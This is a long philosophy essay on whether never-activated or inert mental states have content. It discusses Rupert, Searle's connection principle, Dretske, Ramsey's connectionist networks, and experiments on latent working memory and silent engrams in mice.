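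But people who grow up without snakes, unlike people who starve, can be healthy. Some live on islands that have no snakes, and a psychologist might well compare them with people on the mainland. In that comparison, whether a person has met snakes does make a difference to whether M is about snakes. So this combination is weaker than the others, because it holds only if we compare lives that all include a few snakes.

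The example also takes Rupert's theory beyond the cases he had in mind. He meant this principle to apply only to simple symbols whose reference the person's intentions haven't helped to fix. He doubts that it covers concepts of particular species and thinks it more likely to cover general concepts that infants have early, such as OBJECT.

### Content before the first activation

No snake has ever activated any symbol in the Roberta who grew up without snakes, so the success rate of snakes for M is zero by Rupert's stipulation. Dogs and parrots have activated many of her symbols but never M, so their rates are zero too. No kind has a higher rate than the others, so M is about nothing.

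Yet her genes may still have prepared M for snakes in just the way Kõiv describes, so M can be on its way to becoming an innate concept without having any content yet. If the first snake arrives tomorrow and activates M, the rate for snakes becomes 1/1, or 100%. It doesn't matter that the snake also activates the state that speeds up her heart, since Rupert counts the whole event once. But Rupert wants to use statistical standards to decide when one kind is far enough ahead of the rest, and a single animal is a very small sample. If a legless lizard had come ashore first and activated M, the rate for lizards would have been 100%.

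The interval before the first encounter may hardly matter for the concepts that Rupert thinks his principle covers, because babies encounter objects almost immediately. If the principle also covers a concept like SNAKE, the interval matters, since some people don't see a snake for years and some never do. Rupert leaves open whether encounters that haven't happened should sometimes count. If they counted for M, his theory would give it content now, but only by adopting the dispositional answer.

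This is why the eight consistent combinations don't settle whether M is already about snakes. Kõiv asks whether a concept can be innate and also get its content from causal relations to the world. One can answer yes without saying that the concept has that content before it is first activated. Khalidi's notion separates innateness from present content even further, because it doesn't require M to exist yet. A song can be innate in a chick that can't sing yet, and SNAKE could be innate in Roberta now if a brief glimpse of a snake would cause her brain to build M. Descartes's comparison with gout fits this notion well.

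On a historical account, a representation by definition has no content until it is activated. The acquisition account is less strict because a representation can be acquired before it is activated. For example, Roberta might see a snake one afternoon, and her brain might form the representation M while she sleeps. M then stays inactive for a month, until she sees another snake. On the acquisition account, M can be about snakes throughout that month because a snake caused her to acquire it, but it could not have had this content before she saw the first snake.

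If M was present from birth, an acquisition theory doesn't explain how it got its content. The external causes of M were things like food and warmth, which M isn't about. An acquisition theorist could count the snakes that shaped the brains of Roberta's ancestors among the causes, which would give M its content from birth. But the theory would then rely on the same events as a teleological theory, and would have to explain why a cause from before Roberta was born is part of how she acquired the concept.

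Of the three accounts, only the dispositional one allows M to have content before it is first activated and before Roberta encounters her first snake, without appealing to her ancestors. M has content as soon as the sustaining mechanism is complete, provided the account can exclude hoses from that content. The mechanism need not be innate. Suppose a surgeon connects some unused neurons in Roberta's brain to her visual system so that platypuses would activate them, and so that she would reason about platypuses sensibly if they did. Her genes didn't prepare these neurons for platypuses, and people don't normally acquire concepts through surgery. But if M is about snakes just because of how snakes would affect it, then the new state is about platypuses by the time she wakes up.

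## Stored beliefs and unconscious states

M is unusual because it has never been active. Most of what people believe has been in their thoughts at some time, but isn't now. A sleeping herpetologist still believes that snakes shed their skins. She has seen many snakes, so her belief has the history that M lacks. But she isn't thinking about snakes, and it is not obvious what makes anything in her sleeping brain about them.

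### Stored beliefs and dispositions to believe

Suppose someone asks the woman chopping onions for the last two digits of her telephone number, and then whether the number has more digits than a dog has legs. She answers both questions immediately. She learned the two digits years ago and has remembered them since, but she had never compared the number of digits with the number of a dog's legs and had to work out the answer, however quickly.

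In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one a person already has but isn't thinking about, like the woman's belief about the last two digits. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief, which is all she had about the dog. The difference is clearer in the case of a man standing in front of a red door with his eyes shut. He would believe the door was red as soon as he opened his eyes, but nobody would say he believes it already.

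This resembles the difference between a magnet and an iron nail that someone could magnetise. We can't tell the two cases apart by how quickly the woman answers, but we might by how brain damage affects her answers. A small injury could make her forget the last two digits but nothing else. It is hard to see how an injury could remove only her answer about the dog, because she would work it out again from what she knows about telephones and dogs.

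A dispositional account of content explains what gives an existing state its content. It doesn't apply to beliefs a person hasn't formed, so it doesn't require that every disposition to believe be a belief. If every such disposition were a belief, she would have endlessly many beliefs about her telephone number.

### Activation by the world and retrieval by thought

As described so far, M has only the disposition to be activated by snakes. The herpetologist's stored belief can also be retrieved by her own thoughts. It might come to mind when a student asks her a question or when she plans a lecture.

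Most things that would trigger retrieval of the belief are not what it is about. If the belief were about whatever would activate it, it would be partly about students and lectures. This is the disjunction problem again, and here the wrong causes may greatly outnumber the right ones. A dispositional theorist will probably reply that the belief gets its content from its concepts and how they are combined. SNAKE is about snakes because snakes would activate it, and it stays joined to the other concepts in the belief overnight. On this view, retrieval explains how she can use the belief but does not determine its content.

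A mental state can be disposed to be triggered by something in the world without being disposed to produce conscious thoughts about it, and vice versa. Snakes might activate a state in a man that makes him jump, even though he can never bring a thought of snakes to mind. A woman who has lost all her senses might lie in bed thinking about the snakes of her childhood. On an account that bases content on dispositions to be triggered by the world, the man's state can be about snakes. The woman's case is harder for this account because no snake could now activate her concept, so the theorist has to say that her condition only masks the disposition. Someone who thinks that content depends on conscious thought can easily accept that the woman's concept is about snakes, but will doubt that the man's state is.

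### Searle's connection principle

John Searle held that content depends on conscious thought. He argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that every unconscious state with content must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Two years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he set out the argument in seven steps:

1. Some things only behave as if they had content. Water running downhill seems to look for the easiest route, but it isn't looking for anything. Only genuine content is mental.
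2. Unconscious beliefs have genuine content. A man in a dreamless sleep literally believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Any state with genuine content represents things under some aspects and not others, and these aspects matter to the person. A man can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff.
4. No description of behaviour or neurons in their own terms fully captures the aspect. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H2O.
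5. While the man is asleep, his unconscious beliefs consist entirely of facts about his neurons.
6. So his beliefs can have aspects only in the sense that they are possible conscious thoughts.
7. So an unconscious belief is a feature of the brain that is able to cause conscious thoughts with the right aspects.

Searle calls the conclusion the connection principle. It allows for beliefs that a person can't bring to mind, because repression or brain damage may block the brain's capacity to make them conscious without removing that capacity, much as a mask blocks a disposition. Searle compares an unconscious belief to bleach in a bottle. Calling the liquid bleach describes what it can do, even while it isn't doing it.

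M seems to satisfy the principle without ever having been active, since a snake would give Roberta a conscious thought that M would help cause. But the principle seems too broad. The brain of the woman with the onions could also cause a conscious thought about a dog's legs, although she had no stored belief about them. Searle needs another way to distinguish a stored belief from a readiness to form one.

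An externalist will reject the fifth step. The sleeping man's beliefs may also depend on his past and on laws that link his brain to the world, just as an aunt is still an aunt when she is asleep. Searle could answer that such links don't distinguish aspects, because whatever links a state to water also links it to H2O. That seems right, but the way the brain stores the concepts might distinguish them. The concept H2O plausibly has HYDROGEN as a part and WATER doesn't, and a brain could preserve this difference overnight. Searle would say that we still have to infer the aspect from the neurons. But we also have to infer from the motion of a pan's molecules that it is hot, and this doesn't show that the heat is something extra. Searle insists that his point isn't about what anyone can know, but his main evidence for it is that we need an inference.

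The comparison with bleach raises another difficulty, because bleach can make things white without being white. Likewise, something that can cause a thought about Denver need not be about Denver. According to the second step, the sleeping man has a belief with genuine content, but according to the seventh, he has only the power to produce a thought with that content. Searle might reply that "belief", like "bleach", names a power, so the man literally believes what we say he does. But then the aspect belongs to the thought he would have if he woke up. Descartes's comparison with gout was loose in the same way.

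### States that can never become conscious

Searle's main target was cognitive science. Linguists and psychologists often explain behavior with rules that nobody can become aware of by introspection. Searle calls mental states that are inaccessible in this way "deep unconscious" and denies that any have content. On his view, the brain mechanisms behind speech produce a pattern useful to the speaker, and linguists mistake a description of this pattern for a rule that she represents. He compares the change he wants to the one Darwin brought about in biology.

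Searle considers the objection that a state might be a desire for water even if its owner could never be aware of it. Suppose that everyone who wants water has a certain brain configuration. Scientists then find healthy people who have the configuration and look for water but can't become conscious of wanting it because of how their brains are built. Searle replies that the configuration can still cause the conscious desire, and that something in these people blocks it.

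Searle's reply makes it hard to exclude the rules of grammar. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that would let people introspect the mental processes they use in speaking. If such a pill is possible, one could say that something in ordinary brains blocks our awareness of grammar too. He would then have to explain why the healthy people in his example have a blocked desire while the rest of us have no blocked knowledge of grammar.

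Searle denies that a zombie, here a creature that is never conscious but acts as if it wanted things, could have states with content. He argues that nothing about it would settle whether it wanted water or H2O, and he uses Quine's argument about rabbits and their parts to support this. But if Quine's argument works, it is unclear how consciousness helps. When Roberta sees a snake, her experience may not settle whether she is thinking of a snake or of undetached snake parts any more than her neurons do.

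Fodor and Lepore doubt that the principle has a clear meaning. They look for a plausible version that conflicts with cognitive science and don't find one. Their example is the claim that people who learn English unconsciously accept that a noun phrase is a "bounding node", which is roughly a limit on how far a question word can move from its usual place in a sentence.

The principle conflicts with linguistics only if it means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. It might instead mean that a creature with no conscious states can't have states with content, which linguists can accept because people who learn English are conscious much of the time. Or it might mean that any content an unconscious state has could also belong to some conscious state, which linguists can also accept because they consciously think about bounding nodes at work.

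Fodor and Lepore think this version is implausible. They argue that a particular doubt could not have been a belief, because a state can't change its mental kind and remain the same state. A state's kind depends at least partly on what it can cause, and making a state conscious changes what it can cause. So a conscious version of an unconscious state might be a different state.

They illustrate this with the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People's wrong guesses tend to have the same first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern as the right word. On one theory, each word has a representation with a level of excitation between 0 and 1. When the level passes a threshold, the person becomes conscious of the word and says it. Below the threshold, the representation produces near misses. Fodor and Lepore suggest that no event of having the word on the tip of one's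 tongue could have been an event of remembering it. Similarly, Paul Revere's shout that the British were coming probably couldn't have been a whisper, although a whisper could have had the same content.

They admit that this objection is technical, and Searle can avoid it. In his seventh step, Searle says that an unconscious state can cause a conscious thought, and a cause need not be identical to its effect. But then he has to explain how the cause has the content of the effect, which was the difficulty with bleach. Their other complaint, that Searle doesn't explain what consciousness contributes to content, is harder to avoid. As they see it, his only argument is that he can't think of anything else that separates genuine content from as-if content, and they say he doesn't explain why it shouldn't be relative humidity instead.

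### Accounts that start from consciousness

Several philosophers have since argued that content comes from phenomenal character, or what it is like to be in a conscious state. Angela Mendelovici, who devised the example of intrinsic heaviness, and Uriah Kriegel are among the best known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, the strongest version of the view says that no other kind of content exists. Few philosophers hold it, though Pitt, who posed the dilemma about innate concepts, has defended it. The entry says that this version has trouble with stored beliefs, since it isn't clear that there are enough conscious states of the right kind to account for them.

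Critics think this refutes the whole approach. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), a post on the Brains blog, calls the approach a nonstarter as a general account because so much content is unconscious. Defenders of the approach have several replies.

One view, Searle's, is that a dormant state gets its content from the conscious thought it would cause. But a stored state can cause many conscious thoughts. A man's memory of a dog bite might make him think of the dog, the hospital or the word "rabies", depending on what reminded him of it. Only some of these thoughts express what he remembers. So the theorist needs a way to choose the effects that determine a state's content without relying on that content. Causal theorists have the same difficulty choosing among a state's causes.

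Another reply is that dormant states get their content from interpretation. Kriegel has proposed that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would give it, so its content comes from the interpreter's conscious thoughts. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici makes the believer her own interpreter. She argues that we make up our beliefs, but that doing so brings them into existence, so the fiction comes true. On this view, the herpetologist believes that snakes shed their skins because she ascribes this belief to herself.

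On Mendelovici's approach, M presumably has no content, not even derived content, because Roberta doesn't know that M exists and has never ascribed any thoughts about snakes to herself. Kriegel's interpreter could say that M is about snakes. But the interpreter's evidence would be M's dispositions, which are also compatible with M being about things shaped like snakes. If the interpreter has a principle for choosing between these contents, a dispositional theorist could adopt it too; otherwise, the choice is arbitrary.

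A bolder reply is to accept the consequence. Voltolini (2024), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, holds that a state is mental only if its owner is aware of it in experience, so stored beliefs are not mental states. Neither is M, nor any state the herpetologist is in during dreamless sleep. Voltolini thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, and his view removes the need to explain borrowed content. But it makes ordinary explanations of action harder. Fodor and Lepore point out that people put sugar in their coffee to make it sweet, usually without consciously thinking "this will sweeten it". If only conscious states can have content, that belief can't literally be among the causes of what they do.

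Coleman instead separates the qualities that carry content from our awareness of them. If there can be mental qualities that nobody is conscious of, a dormant state could have content of its own. This keeps the link between content and quality and allows for Freud's unconscious. However, it gives up much of what made consciousness an attractive starting point. We know from our own case that conscious experiences exist, but we have no such reason to think that a sleeping brain contains unfelt qualities. It is also unclear why M should have such qualities rather than the neurons that control Roberta's breathing.

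### Memory without sustained activity

Searle's fifth step left open what a brain keeps when a person isn't thinking about something. Psychologists have studied this in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while someone uses it. They long assumed that neurons keep firing for as long as a person keeps something in mind. On a newer account, firing temporarily changes the strength of the connections between neurons, so the memory can last while the neurons are quiet. Supporters of this account call such memories activity-silent.

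Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, tested this in four experiments. In each trial, participants had to remember two items from different categories (words, faces or directions of motion). A cue told them which item the first test would be about. After that test, a second cue told them which item the second test would be about, with both items equally likely. So after the first cue, participants could ignore the other item for the moment but still had to remember it.

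In the first experiment, the researchers scanned participants' brains and trained a computer program to recognise an item's category from the pattern of activity. After the first cue, the evidence for the uncued item's category fell to the level for a category that had not appeared in the trial. When the second cue picked out that item, the evidence returned, and participants usually answered correctly.

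In the second experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and delivered a magnetic pulse through the skull two to three seconds after the first cue. Over 18 sessions and 2,952 trials, the program could briefly identify the category of the uncued item after the pulse. This happened even when they aimed the pulse at a region that responded best to a different category, though the evidence for this was weaker.

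The third experiment repeated this with a pulse to the same region in everyone, and added a pulse after the second cue, when participants no longer needed the uncued item. The first pulse brought back the uncued category, with a Bayes factor of 9.8, meaning the data were 9.8 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. For the second pulse, the data were 3.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

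These results bear on the difference between a stored state and a readiness to form one. The pulse carried no information about faces or words, so if it brought back a face rather than a word, the difference must already have been in the participant's brain, even though the program couldn't detect it. The pulse was also a trigger in the strict sense, since it activated the memory without being evidence for anything. Nobody would say that a memory of a face is partly about magnets because a magnet can activate it, so the experiment is a real example of the problem that electrodes cause for Fodor's theory.

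The program could detect that a face had come back but not which face, so the pulse might have revived only a general readiness for faces. Rose and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment in which the first test sometimes showed the uncued item, which participants were supposed to reject. They wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse (p = .01), which suggests that the pulse had brought back the particular item.

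Later work has complicated this. Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, noted that the items participants no longer needed had also been in memory longer, but concluded that the extra time did not make the difference. They returned to the question in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority* (2026) with twelve participants, compared with only six in the third experiment of 2016.

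This time, the uncued item became detectable at the time of the pulse if participants might still need it. But items they no longer needed also became detectable, about a second later. These times are approximate because each point in the analysis combined a second and a half of data. Fulvio and Postle also mention two problems with calling this reactivation. The program couldn't detect the cued item before the pulse either, so there was no sign that the two items had been in different states. Both items also tended to become easier to detect as the test approached, perhaps because participants were preparing for it.

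Other researchers doubt that the memories are silent at all. Fulvio and Postle cite studies by Thomas Christophel and others that detected the uncued item without a pulse, by training the program on uncued items. In some studies, the pattern for an uncued item was a kind of reverse of the pattern for a cued one, so a program trained on cued items could have missed it. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* also reports that people and animals are more likely to make errors on trials where sustained firing is weaker, which suggests that firing matters. In support of silent memories, *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* reports that a trace of an earlier stimulus vanished from the prefrontal cortex of macaques and then reappeared. But the researchers recorded from only one area, so the information could have been somewhere else in the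 meantime.

The dispute is about the vehicle of a memory, so its outcome matters to neuroscientists but much less to a theory of content. A weak pattern of firing that the person isn't aware of needs an explanation of its content just as much as a set of altered connections does. The program's success doesn't supply that explanation, because it shows only that the activity varies with the category of the item, as smoke varies with fire.

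The experiments also do not favour one account of content over another. Searle can say that the connections were able to cause a conscious thought of the face, and Voltolini can say that nothing mental was there until they did. The participants had seen every item a few seconds earlier, so a historical theorist can say that the memory was about a particular face because that face had produced it. A dispositional theorist may have to agree, because an identical twin's face would presumably activate the same memory. M has no such history. A magnetic pulse might show that M was in Roberta's brain before she saw a snake, but she would still need some relation to snakes for M to be about them.

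## Representations that cause nothing

The memories in those experiments became inactive for a few seconds and then active again when participants needed them. Some states never become active again because nothing in ordinary life would activate them, and others become active but have no effects. Suppose a small stroke destroys every connection leading out of M but spares the ones leading in. A snake in plain view would still activate M, but M would no longer make Roberta look at it, step back or think anything. On a dispositional account, M seems to be about snakes just as it was before the stroke, but it is hard to see what we would gain by describing M that way.

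### The argument from explanatory idleness

One can turn this doubt into an argument about all inert states:

1. We attribute content to people's states in order to explain what they do and think.
2. An inert state explains nothing that anyone does or thinks.
3. We have no ground for attributing content to a state if doing so would explain nothing.
4. So we have no ground for attributing content to an inert state.

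The argument doesn't apply to every state that happens to cause nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe such a state in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. She goes there only because she wants to talk to the assistant. Her desire to send e-mail plays no part in the decision, yet it is still a desire to send e-mail. If she hadn't wanted to talk to anyone, she might have gone to the office just to send e-mail. M after the stroke differs from Alice's desire because it would cause nothing on any occasion.

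An inert state may also have parts that are in use elsewhere. Suppose the man who can't recall his childhood neighbour's name still has a trace of the belief that she kept bees. He uses his concepts of bees and neighbours every week, and they have whatever content is needed to explain his other thoughts. The trace could get much of its content from these concepts, as a sentence in an unopened book gets its meaning from words that people use every day. M can't get its content this way if it has no parts.

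The weakest part of the argument is the claim that we need an explanatory ground in each case. Physicists attribute mass to things to explain how they move, but they also attribute it to a boulder that nothing will ever push. We would have reason to drop a property that never explained anything, as chemists dropped phlogiston, but once a property has explained some cases, we attribute it to whatever else meets the same conditions. On a dispositional account, M meets the conditions for being about snakes, because snakes would still activate it in the right way.

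So the argument requires a theory on which M doesn't meet the conditions. It also requires a reason to infer that there is no content from the fact that we have no ground for attributing any. A coin at the bottom of the sea lies heads up or tails up even if nobody has any ground for saying which. A theory on which content partly consists in what a state does for its owner would meet both requirements.

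### Dretske on how content explains behaviour

Dretske developed such a theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He began with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would still have shattered if the word had meant something else or nothing. Neurons likewise make muscles contract because of their electrical and chemical properties, so the puzzle is how it could matter what their activity is about.

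Dretske's answer relies on a difference between two kinds of cause. If someone asks why a light came on just now, the answer may be that a visitor pressed the switch. This is a triggering cause. If someone asks why pressing that switch turns on that light, the answer is that an electrician ran a wire between them. This is a structuring cause. Dretske thought that content explains behaviour in the second way. The herpetologist's fear of snakes might have developed like this:

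1. When she was a child, one of her visual states was usually active when a snake was in view and seldom otherwise, so it indicated snakes.
2. A snake bit her, and she learned to step back whenever this state was active. The state acquired this effect because it indicated snakes.
3. The state then had the function of indicating snakes, so it could also get things wrong.
4. Years later, a hose activates the state and she steps back. The activation triggers her movement, but what the state indicated in her childhood explains why the activation has that effect.

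This gives content a role in explanation, and a state that never has such a role has no content of this kind. If the stroke happened before M had been put to use, M could not acquire such content. If the herpetologist had the same stroke at fifty, her visual state would have no further effects, but it would already have acquired its function, and a damaged organ can keep a function that it can't perform. So Dretske's theory supports the argument from idleness only for states that have never been put to use.

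Critics object that Dretske's theory explains the wrong thing, because what the state indicated decades ago is not among the present causes of the herpetologist's movement. Swampman would step back from a hose as quickly as she does, although his states did not come to control his legs through learning. Dretske could accept this, because he was explaining why the herpetologist's state is connected to her movement, not what makes that connection work. But his explanation does not show that the content of a thought helps cause the movement.

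### The job of a representation

William Ramsey, who had written about Alice with Stich and Garon, made a different demand in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), which he called the job description challenge. He argued that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to say what job it does as a representation, besides causing things.

Ramsey thought that states that merely respond to things usually do not qualify as representations. The firing pin of a gun moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. The pin links the trigger to the shot much as a detector in the brain links a stimulus to a response, but nobody thinks the pin represents the pulling of the trigger. A street map is a better example of a representation, because a visitor finds her hotel by relying on the correspondence between the map's lines and the streets, and a mistake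 in the map may explain why she gets lost.

This is a problem for M even without the stroke. If M only passes a signal from Roberta's eyes to her legs, it is like the firing pin, however many snakes she meets. M has a better claim to be a representation if she would use it to work out where a snake might be hiding or whether a guide is telling the truth. Ramsey's demand therefore differs from the argument from idleness, because a state that has effects can still fail to meet it if they are the wrong kind.

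One could reply that a representation's use, like its cause, may be merely possible. A dispositional theorist already lets snakes that never came near Roberta help fix what M is about, so it would be odd for her to insist that M must actually have guided Roberta's behaviour. Robert Cummins and several colleagues argued in 2006 that a system can contain representations whose content it can't yet exploit. They based content on similarity of structure, as between a map and a town. Suppose a hiker has followed the paths on a map for years and now learns to read its contour lines. It seems that she learns to use something the map already contained, since there would have been nothing for her to learn if the lines had acquired their content only when she learned to read them.

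If any possible use were enough, however, everything would represent everything. Some possible creature could use a pebble to stand for snakes. The reply must therefore be limited to uses that the state is already suited to. If a surgeon reconnected M to the rest of Roberta's brain, snakes would make her step back again. If he connected an arbitrary group of neurons to her legs instead, snakes would have no such effect unless he also connected those neurons to her eyes. So M is ready for this use, unlike the other neurons. But this readiness is just M's disposition to be activated by snakes, so a critic who denies that this disposition gives M content has no new reason to change her mind.

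The comparison with merely possible causes also works better for M before the stroke. At that point, Roberta only had to encounter a snake to use M, with no change to her brain. After the stroke, someone would have to repair her brain first. She has at most a disposition to acquire the disposition to use M, like the nail that would attract pins if someone magnetised it. So a theorist can count merely possible uses and still deny that M has content after the stroke.

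### Content in active states

The argument from idleness assumes that content explains something when a state is active. Jacob (2020) argues in *Coping with informational atomism* that Fodor's theory gives content no such explanatory role. "Informational atomism" is Jacob's name for Fodor's view that the content of a simple concept depends only on its lawful connection to a property, not on its relations to other concepts. Being water and being H2O are the same property, so on this view WATER and H2O have the same content.

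In Jacob's example, Oedipus believes that a mug contains water and drinks from it. He doesn't believe that it contains H2O, perhaps because he lacks the concept. The two beliefs would have the same content, yet he could have one without the other, and only the belief about water explains why he drinks. The difference between them must therefore lie in their vehicles, the mental symbols that carry the content. Fodor also held that mental processes respond only to the form of a mental symbol, not to its meaning. Jacob concludes that content becomes irrelevant to explaining what Oedipus does. He finds Fodor's position hardly distinguishable from Stich's view that psychology needs only the form of mental symbols.

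Fodor answered that such cases are exceptions. He thought a psychology of beliefs and desires must assume that people generally know the identities that matter to what they are doing. Jacob replies that Fodor has to treat these exceptions as lapses of rationality, but that failing to know that water is H2O is only a gap in knowledge.

Jacob's example shows only that content isn't the whole explanation. Drinking from the mug relieved Oedipus's thirst partly because his belief was about water and was true. The form of the symbol in his head can explain why his arm moved, but not why moving it got him what he wanted. Jacob's objection also depends on the claim that relations among concepts don't affect content, so it doesn't apply to a dispositional theorist who includes dispositions to reason among those that determine content. Such a theorist can say that WATER and H2O differ in content because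 Oedipus would draw different conclusions with them.

A related worry does apply to the dispositional theorist. On her account, M's content depends on what would activate M in situations that never arise. If a snake makes Roberta jump on Monday, the fact that some other snake would have activated M on Tuesday doesn't help cause the jump. As Jacob reports, Fodor himself stressed that only events are causes. A glass breaks because someone drops it, and its fragility isn't a further cause. The dispositional theorist can agree, since she holds that M is a particular thing in the brain and its activation is an event. But M's content still isn't among the causes of Roberta's jump.

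In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, Bogdan (1989) reaches a similar result without relying on Fodor's atomism. He imagines listening to a conversation in which only some of what he hears moves him to act, because only some of it is new and matters to his plans. If that part had been old news, he would have understood it in the same way and done nothing. He concludes that a state seldom has its effects just because of what it is about. He adds that concepts have effects only through the thoughts and beliefs in which they occur. On this view, even the herpetologist's concept SNAKE causes nothing by itself.

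If these arguments succeed, someone who uses the argument from idleness to deny M content, on the grounds that its content would cause nothing, must also deny content to Oedipus's belief. She can avoid this by requiring a different kind of explanation, such as Dretske's explanation of why a connection exists or an explanation of why an action succeeded. After the stroke, M provides neither. But this standard is weaker, and it is less obvious that every individual state must meet it.

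### Knowledge without separate parts

Alice's two desires are separate states, so it makes sense to say that one was active while the other was not. Ramsey, Stich and Garon think that common sense treats all beliefs and desires this way. In another of their examples, a butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have relied on either belief or on both, but common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he relied on.

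They argue that some neural networks contain nothing like these separate beliefs. Such a network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections, whose strengths are called weights. Their Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units in the middle and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights. It also has 5 biases, which are numbers added to the activity of the hidden and output units.

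They trained the network to classify 16 sentences, 10 true and 6 false. Each sentence was encoded as a row of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for dogs, cats or fish and the last eight for the property attributed to them, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

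The network has in some sense stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a role when the network answered a question about fish. They argue that if human memory works like this, which they don't claim, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

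Several critics proposed that a network's beliefs are dispositions. The sentence "Dogs have fur" produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, which Ramsey and colleagues write as (21, 75, 73, 12). The pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, so it can't be a lasting belief. But the network is always disposed to produce it, just as a sugar lump is always disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last, but object that they aren't separate in the way Clouseau's beliefs are. The same weights underlie all of them, so we can't say that the disposition concerning one sentence helped to produce the network's response to another.

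This reply shows that the dispositions can't serve as Clouseau's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they lack content. Salt's solubility and brittleness are two dispositions, even though a single crystal structure produces both. The network is more troubling for the distinction between a stored belief and a mere readiness to form one. Its training included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", yet its readiness to accept the first sentence and its readiness to accept the second are both dispositions of the same weights. There may be no damage that would remove one and leave the other to be worked out again. Only the training history distinguishes what the network stored from what it would merely conclude.

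Ramsey and colleagues admit that the network might store its sentences separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, and someone who knew the system could still erase just that sentence. They think critics should have to show that this is likely, but grant that discovering such storage in the network would seriously undermine their argument. Theirs was a toy network, and researchers have to test case by case whether a larger one stores or uses a piece of information separately.

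Other critics deny that common sense is at risk even if nothing is stored separately. Egan observes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. The comparison works if common sense includes no view about how brains store beliefs, as Bogdan argues in a later paper. His argument there doesn't depend on his earlier claim that everyday talk of beliefs is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not an early theory of the mind.

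The claim that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train may then mean only that he would withdraw the accusation if he learned that the train was running, but not if he learned that the hotel was open. This could be true even if the same weights stored both beliefs. But it would not give each belief its own vehicle, and in a dispositional account the theorist starts with a vehicle and asks what would activate it. For a network like this, the theorist has to assign content to the patterns of activity that the weights can produce. If nobody ever presents a particular sentence to the network, the pattern for that sentence is possible but never occurs.

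### Silent memories in mice

The mouse brain provides an example of a state that keeps its effects but loses its ordinary triggers. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2015 a team at MIT studied engrams in mice whose genes allowed the researchers to mark whichever neurons were active during a chosen period. The marked neurons then made a protein that caused them to fire in response to blue light. The main experiment went as follows:

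1. The researchers gave mice foot shocks in one chamber, B, and marked the neurons that were active at the time in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.
2. Immediately afterwards they injected some mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and so disrupts the formation of lasting memories. The others received salt water.
3. A day later they returned the mice to chamber B. The mice that had received salt water froze, as frightened mice do. The drugged mice froze much less (p < .005).
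4. The next day they put the mice in a different chamber, A, for twelve minutes, switching the blue light off and on every three minutes. Neither group froze while the light was off. Both froze while it was on, and the drugged mice froze as much as the others.
5. A day after that, back in chamber B, the drugged mice were still amnesic (p < .05).

Light alone didn't frighten the mice, since those that had been in chamber B without shocks didn't freeze when the researchers lit their marked neurons. Light also failed to bring back a memory when the researchers had disrupted activity further along the hippocampus during training, presumably because the memory had never formed properly.

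Another experiment tested whether the trace was specific to a place. The team marked the neurons that were active while mice explored chamber A without shocks, then gave the drug to 11 mice and salt water to 11 others. Later they activated those neurons with light while shocking the mice. Both groups then froze in chamber A but not in chamber B, while mice shocked without light froze in neither. So the marked neurons were connected with chamber A in particular, even in mice given the drug.

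In undrugged mice, the marked neurons received stronger connections than their unmarked neighbours and had more of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals. In drugged mice, these differences were missing. But marked neurons in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to marked neurons in the next region than to unmarked ones. The team suggested that this pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthening the connections allows ordinary cues to activate it. They later called such memory traces silent engrams.

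The philosopher Sarah Robins discussed experiments of this kind in 2018, using a distinction from the biologist Richard Semon. Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904 for the memory trace, and called the process by which a cue activates it "ecphory". Researchers ordinarily observe the two together, so when an animal fails to remember, they can't tell whether it has lost the trace or only the means of reaching it. Robins pointed out that light lets them activate the trace without the usual process. The drugged mice's failure in chamber B then looks like a failure of ecphory.

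Silent engrams can form without drugs. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old. At 63 days, shining light on the neurons marked in infancy made the mice freeze. The light did not have this effect on mice that had been in the same chamber without shocks. The forgotten name of a childhood neighbour might survive in a similar way, though nobody has tested this in people.

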